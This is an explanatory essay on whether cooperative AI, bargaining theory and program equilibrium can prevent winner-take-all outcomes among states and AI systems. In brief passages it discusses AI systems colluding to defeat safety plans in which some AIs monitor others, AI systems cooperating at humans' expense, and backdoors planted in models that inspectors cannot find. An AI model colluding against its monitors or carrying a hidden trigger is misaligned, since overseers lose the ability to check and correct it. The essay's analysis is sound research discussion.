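# Can cooperative AI and bargaining between AI systems prevent winner-take-all outcomes?

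## What cooperative AI is and why it might prevent a single winner

Cooperative AI is research on AI that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It draws on machine learning, game theory, economics and political science. It covers both AI tools that help humans reach agreements and AI agents that negotiate for them. Some researchers hope that AI systems that are better at bargaining and making credible promises will help rival states and companies settle disputes without war and without one of them taking everything. Sceptics reply that bargaining does not protect those who have no bargaining power.

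Suppose two states each have advanced AI and expect enormous gains from it. Each government would rather share the gains than fight over them, but fears that the other will use a temporary lead to take all of them. That fear gives each government a reason to race for the lead itself, or to attack while it still can.

People often confuse three possible bad outcomes: destructive conflict, concentration of power, and exclusion. Destructive conflict means war, or threats that someone carries out, and it leaves both states worse off than an agreement would have. Concentration of power means that one party comes to control far more than the rest. The extreme case is a winner-take-all outcome, in which one state, company, group or AI system gains lasting control over nearly everything of value. Exclusion means that cooperation among insiders harms outsiders, and the gravest version here is AI systems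 cooperating with each other at the expense of humans. A remedy for one of these outcomes may not help with another, or may make it worse. For example, surrender ends a war but gives the winner everything. Two powers could also avoid both war and domination by dividing the rest of the world between them, at the expense of everyone else.

### How cooperative skill could help rivals reach a deal

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, is the field's founding statement. It distinguishes cooperative AI from alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what the person or organisation behind it intends. Alignment is "vertical", between a human and a machine that works for that human, while cooperative AI is mainly "horizontal", between parties with separate interests. Cooperative AI takes those interests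 as given, so it offers no way to change the aims of a government that wants to dominate.

Cooperative AI can still help, because rivals nearly always have some interest in common. Game theorists have classified the simplest games, in which two players have two options each, by how the players rank the outcomes. Of the 144 such games, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. That is a good reason to expect room for deals, though the count doesn't measure how large the shared gains are or who would get them.

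Dafoe and colleagues group the skills that rivals need into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding means predicting what others will do and why. In their example, two researchers choose between problems C and D. If both work on C, each gets a payoff of 1, the best result for both. The row player is equally happy if both choose D, but gets −0.1 from working on C alone. The column player does better with C whatever the other does. If the row player does not know this, it may pick D for safety, and both miss out on the payoff of 1. If it does know, it can safely choose C. Likewise, a government would have less reason to race if it could tell that its rival wanted only a share, and trusted AI advisers might help it find out.

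It is hard to learn the truth through communication when the other side has a motive to lie. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each can announce that they will drive straight, and each can pretend not to hear. Dafoe and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that let someone use information for one narrow purpose while its owner otherwise keeps it private. In principle, a state could use them to let a rival check a single fact about its AI programme without revealing the rest.

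Even with perfect information, players may fail to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, and both know this in advance. But one player could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other would then get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it would cooperate.

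This works only if the promise is a credible commitment, one that others have good reason to believe. The two powers would each need to promise not to exploit a future lead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the First World War as a possible example of what can happen when such a promise isn't credible. On one historical hypothesis, Germany feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia had no way to commit to not using that strength later. Reputation, contracts, trusted third parties and tamper-resistant hardware can all make promises more credible. AI agents might add a new method, since programs can in theory read each other's code before they act. Game theorists study this idea as program equilibrium.

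Institutions, finally, are rules and norms that change the parties' incentives. If the same parties meet repeatedly, or link one dispute to others as states do in trade negotiations, a party that cheats now loses something later. AI could help design rules under which parties do best by stating their interests truthfully. Commitment and institutions are the skills most relevant to the fear that the other side will take everything. Great inequality also weakens these two the most, because a penalty deters a party only while someone can still impose it.

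### The hypothesis that broad competence is beneficial

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely distributed increases in cooperative skill will tend to raise welfare broadly, after subtracting the harms. They do not assume that more cooperation is always good, and they give three arguments for their hypothesis.

The first argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate. Harm to outsiders is a side effect, and if nearly everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct benefits should often outweigh that harm. The paper says that the strength of this argument depends on the social context.

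They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as chess lessons for both players leave the balance between them unchanged, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They admit that this holds best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion, they rely on deterrence and cite the restraint that nuclear-armed leaders have shown towards each other. But the gains cancel out only if both sides improve at about the same rate, so the argument doesn't apply to a contest where one side pulls ahead.

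The remaining argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells joined into organisms, and tribes grew into cities and then territorial states. This argument offers the weakest reassurance to anyone worried about a single winner. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dafoe and colleagues write that competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions. States grew by conquest as well as by agreement, and a pattern of large units absorbing small ones could end with one unit absorbing the rest.

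Dafoe and colleagues concede considerable downsides. Criminals can cooperate, as can firms that fix prices, and greater cohesion inside one country can endanger its rivals. Many of the skills are also useful for coercion. Understanding a counterpart well includes knowing where it is vulnerable, and someone who can make a credible promise can usually make a credible threat. Researchers cannot simply remove the coercive part, because cooperation often depends on punishment. A contract, for example, works partly because each signatory accepts a penalty for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring tools with a cooperative bias, such as contracts that need every party's consent, over devices that let one party bind itself alone.

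None of this guarantees that Cooperative AI will prevent concentration of power. The hypothesis covers only gains that are "broadly distributed", so it leaves out the case where one actor gets the best negotiators first. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether the effects might depend on how power and cooperative skill are distributed, but leave the question open.

A deeper reason the promise is missing is that cooperation, as they define it, is an improvement on what would happen otherwise. Suppose a weak state could expect to keep 2 per cent of some disputed resource after a war, and a treaty offers it 5 per cent. If the stronger state would lose more by fighting than the 3 per cent it gives up, both gain from the treaty, but the result is still close to winner-take-all because the stronger state gets 95 per cent.

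### Alignment, niceness and super-cooperative AI

Allan Dafoe, the first author, now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he mainly argued that alignment is not enough for a good outcome. If developers had solved alignment only 90 per cent but humanity were well coordinated, people could limit AI to safe uses. With perfect alignment but no coordination, each great power would build AI systems that serve its own interests and conflict with those of rival powers. Dafoe points to past wars and nuclear brinkmanship as a guide to the stakes.

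That is a strong argument for wanting coordination among great powers, but research on cooperative skill might not supply it. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on this, asking whether companies would build the skill anyway, since any useful agent needs to cooperate. Dafoe agrees that they will build some of it, but he bets that extra work now would bring the skill earlier relative to the other capabilities of the AI systems in use.

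Wiblin also remarks that chatbots already seem very cooperative. Dafoe answers that this confuses skill with niceness. A cooperatively skilled agent finds deals that benefit both sides and gets them to hold, but it need not be generous and may bargain hard. He expects people to want this kind of agent to represent them, since they don't want a negotiator who gives away their money out of kindness. He mentions the idea of putting two such agents in a sealed box that releases only a proposed deal or the news that there is none, so that neither side's secrets leak. The distinction between skill and niceness matters for weak parties because a skilled and faithful agent of a dominant power has no reason to leave them more than it must.

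Some researchers expect AI systems' ability to cooperate to grow along with their general ability, until they can settle even global disputes. Dafoe calls this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that outperforms skilled humans at most tasks. He associates the view with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who in his account agree that such cooperation is very important but expect it as a by-product of progress. If they are right, there is little need to invest in it separately.

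Dafoe gives several reasons to doubt that cooperative skill will arrive automatically in AI systems, though they fall well short of showing that it cannot. Humans share a biology and much of a culture, so they can guess each other's aims, and democracies can read each other's newspapers, but AI systems might have goals that no human has. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a double-or-nothing coin toss, but an AI system might value each extra unit of wealth as much as the last and be willing to take the bet. Such a system would also give up less for the safety of a compromise, which would make it harder to share power with. Inspecting a system's internal workings might restore trust, but a negotiator has little reason to let its opponent look inside. Even if it did, the inspector might miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted by the system's makers that completely changes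 its behaviour.

In the interview, Dafoe describes an idea from Shulman that is the most ambitious answer discussed to the commitment problem. Two rival AI systems jointly build a third, each verifies that it has no backdoor and no bias towards the other side, and both then hand over power to it. Wiblin compares plans that rely on solving the commitment problem to plans that wait for philosophers to explain consciousness. Dafoe agrees that nobody should count on a solution, though he thinks AI may get further than people expect. If Shulman's plan worked, neither rival would have won, but a single system would make the decisions for both. Whether the rivals shared power would depend on the terms written into that system and on whether those terms lasted.

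Success would also worsen the problem of exclusion. Dafoe warns that if AI systems can cooperate with each other much better than with humans, humans may get left behind as trading partners and decision-makers. Wiblin compares this to the position of farm animals, which did not share in the gains from human cooperation because they cannot negotiate at all. Collusion is a nearer danger, because many safety plans use some AI systems to watch others and fail if those systems collude. Dafoe calls this probably one of the biggest downsides of the research programme. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as critics who have argued for the opposite order of development, in which AI becomes brilliant at subjects such as materials science while remaining socially and strategically simple, and so easier for humans to manage.

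### The organisations behind the research

Dafoe helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work in the field. Its researchers organised the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which sorts the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination is failure between agents that want the same thing. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to fade as AI systems improve. They do not expect this of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' incentives and may get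 worse as the agents become more capable. Collusion is unwanted cooperation at someone else's expense, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome, among parties whose interests partly clash, that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. A world in which one party owns everything need not count as conflict under this definition, because nobody else can get more unless the owner gets less. A winner-take-all outcome therefore need not count as a failure under any of the three headings. Hammond and colleagues come closest to discussing such an outcome in a short passage on "agentic inequality". People with stronger or more numerous agents might out-negotiate and exploit people with weaker ones, and the power to make credible commitments could widen the gap. They suggest that governments could subsidise access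 to AI resources to prevent this, but leave open how to build agents that can hold their own against more powerful ones.

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered researchers grants of up to $1 million. The grants are for realistic test environments, the study of large networks of agents, methods of oversight, and the identity, reputation and commitment systems that agents would need to trust each other. Unequal power between the parties is not among these four priorities, but the call is indirectly linked to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites as one inspiration a thesis from ARIA, a British government research funder, that secure contracts between agents, without intermediaries, can "preserve pluralism". This claim about keeping power spread out is plausible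 where many parties of similar strength need each other, but much less obvious where one party can do without the rest.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that shares people and interests with the Foundation, mainly studies how very capable AI systems, or humans who rely on them, might come into conflict through war, extortion and threats. Its researchers warn that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more powerful. They also worry about commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does.

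In 2020 the Center left open whether a unipolar world, which one actor dominates, would be better at avoiding failures of cooperation than a multipolar one, in which several share power. A unipolar world seems better at first sight, because the dominant actor has no equal left to fight. But the Center said the matter is probably less simple, given how scholars of international relations have debated which distributions of power are safest. It also limited the comparison to the time after one actor has achieved dominance. The danger may be greatest before then, because a rival that sees dominance coming has a reason to fight while it still has a chance.

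## What game theory says about bargaining between AI systems

War destroys lives and resources, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked how rational governments could still end up at war. His model is about states, but it doesn't require the parties to be human, and researchers who study conflict between AI systems have used it.

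### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself. A can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5, and B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, which means A gets less than 0.7. The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to war, here those that give A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if A wins with probability p, and fighting leaves A worse off by c and B by d, the range runs from p − c to p + d.

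The range is as wide as the sum of the two costs, and it always contains p. A deal therefore saves the costs of war but leaves each side with roughly what its strength would have won. Fearon also measures the costs relative to the value of the prize, which matters if the prize is control over advanced AI. If the same war were about something ten times as valuable, each side's cost would count as only 0.01, and the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but a small misjudgement could lead them to miss every such deal.

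The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize. A risk-neutral AI system, the kind Dafoe worries about, still meets the second condition, and the damage from war alone gives it a reason to settle. More cautious parties have a wider range of settlements they would both accept.

Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, because the parties could always draw lots if each trusted the other to accept the result.

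The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of how AI might help here. Two countries dispute a territory that they cannot divide, and both trust a simulator that predicts how a war between them would go. They run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. With the numbers above, A's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and B's from 0.3 to 0.4, because they avoid the damage of a war. This works only if both sides give the simulator honest information about their forces and the loser hands over the territory. Even then, one side gets the whole prize, so if the prize were lasting control over advanced AI, the outcome would still be winner-take-all.

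### Why rational parties miss a deal they would both prefer

Private information can cause bargaining to fail. Suppose A puts its chance of winning a war at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A will not accept less than 0.5 of the prize and B will not accept less than 0.6, which adds up to 1.1. No split is acceptable to both whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined losses from war.

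War can also start when both sides agree about the odds. In a simple version of Fearon's model, A demands a share and B either accepts or fights. If A knows B's costs, it demands the most B will accept, so there is no war and A gets the whole benefit of avoiding one. Now suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that war would cost B 0.3, and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. B will accept a demand for 0.7 at either cost, but will accept a demand for 0.9 only at the higher cost. If A expects 0.5 from war, demanding 0.9 gives it an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is better than a certain 0.7. So A rationally makes a demand that has a 40 per cent chance of starting a war.

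B can't prevent this by announcing its true costs, because it would claim to have low costs whether or not it did, so A learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon finds this problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia would have a reason to say this even if it were bluffing, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. Japan knew better than Russia how good the Japanese army was, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about it. A state can make its message more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this can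 also raise the risk of war.

AI might reduce these problems, but not equally. Better forecasting could narrow disagreements that arise because war is complicated and analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. It would help less with secrets, which each side has a reason to keep. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe suggests an AI arbitrator that would propose a settlement after each side told it about its goals, its resources and what it could get without a deal, and perhaps proved these claims. Proof is important because without it each side could exaggerate to the arbitrator just as it does to its rival. Wiblin adds that the parties could first check the same model's record on many earlier disputes, a more exact test than anyone can give a human judge.

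Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. If so, better information could make war rarer without helping anyone predict which disputes will turn violent.

The other main cause is that the sides can't credibly commit to an agreement, as when one side is growing more powerful and would later gain by breaking it. No court can make a great power keep a treaty. Some game theorists have asked whether computer programs could provide some of that enforcement.

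### Programs that read each other's code

In one kind of game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses a move for its player. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2013) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) formalized it, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

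For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Under the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and its victim gets −0.5. If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once and have no reputation to protect.

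The proof assumes that each player carries out the move its program selects. Between states, much of the original problem is ensuring that each side does so, because a government that can switch off its program after its rival has acted has not committed itself to anything.

Requiring an exact copy also makes the arrangement brittle. Two programmers may want the same deal, but if one of them adds a blank line, both programs defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) is one of several attempts to find a less brittle arrangement. Another is FairBot, described by Barasz and colleagues in 2014 and explained in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. Because its decision depends on how the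 other program behaves, differences in wording don't prevent cooperation.

When FairBot meets a program that always defects, it finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although the reasoning looks circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds that proof.

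Lin and colleagues note that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. A FairBot may therefore fail to prove that a partner will cooperate, even when the partner would have done so. Modern AI systems are even harder to analyse because their behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters that another system cannot easily interpret, so some researchers have begun to use language models to write and read ordinary code in such games.

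### What the theorems leave open

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others could hold it to. If the players could produce an outcome by choosing their moves, at random if they like, and that outcome gives every player at least its minimum, then some program equilibrium produces it. The programs follow the agreed plan if all their texts match, and if one player submits a different program, the others punish that player.

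This guarantees very little about fairness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure 0 by defecting. Suppose the two programs agree that the column player always cooperates, while the row player cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. Row then gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3 on average, and column gets 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Column still does better than the 0 it would get by deviating, so this lopsided deal is as stable as the equal one. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The theorem shows that rivals who can read each other's programs could sustain a good deal, but it gives them no way to choose among the many possible deals, so they still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

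A stable deal can also harm those outside it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites shops that promise to match any competitor's price. No seller can then win customers by undercutting the others, so each does best by charging the monopoly price. The promise solves the sellers' commitment problem at the expense of their customers, who are excluded from the deal.

Hidden backdoors are a more basic problem for schemes in which AI systems inspect each other. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says that a backdoor could reverse the meaning of everything else the inspector had read, and that in principle a single artificial neuron might be enough to reverse a system's goals. Wiblin suggests that a government could have an innocent reason to install a backdoor in its own military models, which is to make them misbehave if another country steals them. Dafoe points out that potential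 thieves would then want better tools for finding backdoors, while the owners would want backdoors that those tools can't find. It is unclear which side would win. Until inspectors can rule out backdoors, passing inspection gives weaker assurance than the theorems assume.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the power to make binding demands could lead to disaster. The game of Chicken illustrates why. If both drivers yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither yields, they crash and each gets −10.

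Suppose A throws its steering wheel out of the window while B watches. B now gets −1 by yielding and −10 by driving on, so B yields and A gets 1. B could have done the same to A, so each has an incentive to commit first. But if both throw out their wheels at the same time, neither can yield and both get −10.

An agent may take this risk even if it understands the danger. Suppose the rival has already committed itself with probability t, and will otherwise yield. Committing then gives an average payoff of (1 − t) − 10t, or 1 − 11t, while yielding gives −t. Committing is better whenever t is below 10 per cent. Two agents that each estimate the risk at 5 per cent will both commit and crash.

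Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and give in to any threat that is already binding. The outcome depends on the order in which these agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order of events in time. An agent that works out by reasoning that its rival will never yield is in the same position as a driver in a game of chicken who has seen the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before thinking much, although all of them would be better off if everyone thought for longer.

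Bargaining can fail even when neither side makes greedy demands. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Both are reasonable standards of fairness, but they can produce different splits. When the two systems meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war.

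People rarely get into this kind of trouble, but Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI systems might. He thinks they could bind themselves more firmly than people can, by changing their own code, and that some might be harder to retaliate against or have less reason to care about their reputation. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, though he later added that the problem seemed to him one of the most important to think about.

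Letting rivals watch each other has mixed effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a country that monitors its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, and so avoid making its own commitment at the same time. But openness also makes threats more useful. In the game of Chicken, a driver has little reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen. The other driver could put on a blindfold to make this tactic pointless, but Kokotajlo answers that refusing to look is itself a kind of commitment, and if both drivers do it while expecting the other to yield, they still crash.

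### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable agents would avoid commitment races, in which each side rushes to commit to its demands first. He argues that these races occur only among agents that behave foolishly when they face an apparently committed opponent. His example is the Ultimatum game, in which two players share $10 only if they agree on a split. Suppose he considers $5 each to be fair, and the other player demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, which is less than a fair demand would have earned, however early the player committed to demanding $6.

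This policy has an advantage over the rigid rules in Kokotajlo's example, because a small disagreement about fairness leads only to a small chance of refusal. But the chance is still slightly more than one in six, and a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Between two powers with advanced AI, where refusal might mean war, that would be a terrible risk.

Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such situations well, but he doubts that the first powerful AI systems will all be like that. Developers might build them on textbook theories in which an agent makes the best response to whatever its opponent does, or the systems might adopt such a theory early on, while they are less capable. He still expects AI systems to do better than humans on the whole, but he treats the problem as a priority because the remaining risk seems too high to him.

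Other critics doubt that a full solution exists even in theory, since nobody has turned Yudkowsky's example into a general decision rule. They also point out that his policy deters only opponents that adjust to it. An opponent may have bound itself before learning of the policy, or may have resolved to punish anyone with a different idea of fairness, in the hope that others would adjust to it instead. This objection seems right, because the policy can make greed unprofitable but cannot undo a commitment already made.

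An "updateless" agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw anything. In a game of Chicken, an ordinary agent yields when it sees its rival throw its steering wheel out of the window, but an updateless agent may drive on, because a reputation for doing so discourages rivals from throwing out their wheels. Supporters argue that learning more can't hurt such an agent and that it need not rush, since it can work out later what it would have been wise to commit to. Kokotajlo replies that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at that moment. If it believes that most rivals are cowards, its policy will be to bully them. It is also hard to define what an agent "would have" decided earlier with its present intelligence, because its present understanding includes what it has since learned about its rivals.

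One supporter of the approach suggests that programs first look for a joint plan that both consider best for the group. If they fail to find one, each falls back on a policy that leaves the other slightly worse off than it would have been under such a plan. That gives both a reason to cooperate, but only if they have compatible ideas of what is best for the group, which Kokotajlo's two enemies of bullying did not have.

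A more practical proposal is to delay when commitments become binding. All parties would register their commitments in a shared system that records the time of each. Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice commits to driving straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her move. Both have time to notice the clash. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Only Bob, who committed second, may make his decision depend on Alice's, so he can choose to withdraw if she keeps her commitment. Alice keeps hers, Bob withdraws his, and they do not crash.

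The rule gives Bob a safe way to back down, though it doesn't force him to, and makes clear who is expected to yield. In its basic form it rewards whoever committed first, so it prevents the crash without making the result fairer. The parties could use the extra time to find a deal that suits both better. The protocol fails if they can easily make binding threats outside it, so nearly everyone who matters would have to join. Its designers suggest setting it up early, while nobody knows who will be strongest, because an actor that already has the advantage would probably refuse.

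## Arguments and models for the case where one side is far stronger

Power is most unequal when one side has, or will soon have, a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

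### Peace without a fair division

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.99, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.01 of the prize by fighting. The bargaining range then gives A between 0.98 and 1.00 of the prize. A peaceful deal is possible, but B would get at most 2 per cent, so avoiding war does not ensure a fair division.

B's share also depends on how much it can hurt A. Suppose B is just as likely to lose, but its nuclear weapons would do A damage worth half the prize. A now expects only 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 from fighting, so B could get as much as 51 per cent. This is why much of the debate about decisive strategic advantage is about nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue others but leaves their nuclear deterrents working, from a "strategic monopoly", in which those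 deterrents no longer work. The paper suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might produce a strategic monopoly by locating hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence reliable.

Others doubt that anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat methods of gaining one, even methods devised by a superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Patell and Guest also consider it far from clear that anyone could gain such an advantage, since many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. But a government might start a war because it feared such an advantage, even if the fear were mistaken.

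### Why the weakening side might attack first

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 now and 9 later. A war now would settle who gets all of it and cost each side 1. B has an even chance of winning now, but its chance will soon fall to 0.05.

If A and B fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning all 10 and loses 1 by fighting, so each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Both would prefer an even split, which would give them 5 each. But only 1 can be divided today, so A must promise B another 4 later. By then A would have a 95% chance of winning a war over the remaining 9. It could expect 0.95 × 9 − 1 = 7.55 from fighting, so it would concede at most 9 − 7.55 = 1.45. Even if B takes everything available today, peace gives it at most 2.45, less than the 4 it can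 expect from fighting now. B therefore attacks, although neither side is mistaken about anything.

The speed and size of the shift matter. If B's later chance of winning were 40 per cent, A would concede up to 4.6 later, and B could do better by waiting. Peace is possible here as long as B's chance stays above about 22 per cent. *War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Advanced chips and data centres could be examples, since a state that gave them up to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next.

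B needs some way for A to make commitments that A cannot break later. Better forecasting would not help B here, and might make matters worse by showing B exactly how weak it was going to be.

### Could the future winner promise restraint?

Suppose AI is about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the country could convince its rivals that it would not use this advantage to destroy them as independent states. They call this "trampling". In their models, the American government is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained government would gain nothing from trampling. A rival doesn't know which type it faces, and must decide whether to attack before the United States gains the advantage.

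The government might try to prove its good intentions by immediately paying a large cost, known as a sunk cost. Suppose a preventive war would cost the government 10, and an aggressive government would gain 50 from trampling its rival. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would both avoid the war and trample its rival. An aggressive government would therefore pay any amount that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

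It would be more useful to impose a penalty only if the government breaks its promise, an approach known as tying hands. In the model, even an aggressive government keeps its promise if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling, here 50. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Voters or other states usually punish leaders for broken promises. American voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and other states would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

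Escrow could provide a more concrete penalty. The United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips, which the United States could keep abroad indefinitely and use remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them after a violation. But assets that seem hugely valuable today might matter little to a country that AI had made vastly richer. A country with overwhelming military power might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

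The most ambitious proposals, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the option of trampling. American AI systems might be unable to design decisive weapons, or might refuse to, and some weapons might fire only in response to an attack. A weapon that has to identify who attacked first would be easy to fool. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory would be simpler to build, since it only has to track its own location.

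If such guarantees worked, they would need no penalty. But rivals would have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Even a restricted AI system could do ordinary scientific research that leads to a decisive weapon, and it might help build a successor without the restrictions. Patell and Guest also warn that a technology for permanently fixing how AI systems behave could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

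Another difficulty is that the stronger side's restrained government may be replaced by an aggressive one. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 10 if it fought a preventive war. It then does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10 per cent, however sincere the present government is.

The same calculation shows why uncertainty makes restraint easier. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it for trampling. The overall risk of trampling is 15 per cent, so the rival attacks. If promises, escrow and congressional oversight together cut the 60 per cent to 30, the overall risk falls to 7.5 per cent and the rival holds back. If the rival were certain that the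 United States would gain the advantage, the same measures would leave a 30 per cent risk and fail to prevent the war. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is hard to make credible in the worst case but considerably more promising under realistic uncertainty.

Even complete success would secure only the rival's survival. A country could respect its neighbours' independence and still keep nearly all the gains from AI.

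### Preventing a decisive lead

Other proposals aim to stop any state from gaining such a lead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of an AI system to physical strikes on data centres. They argue that sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

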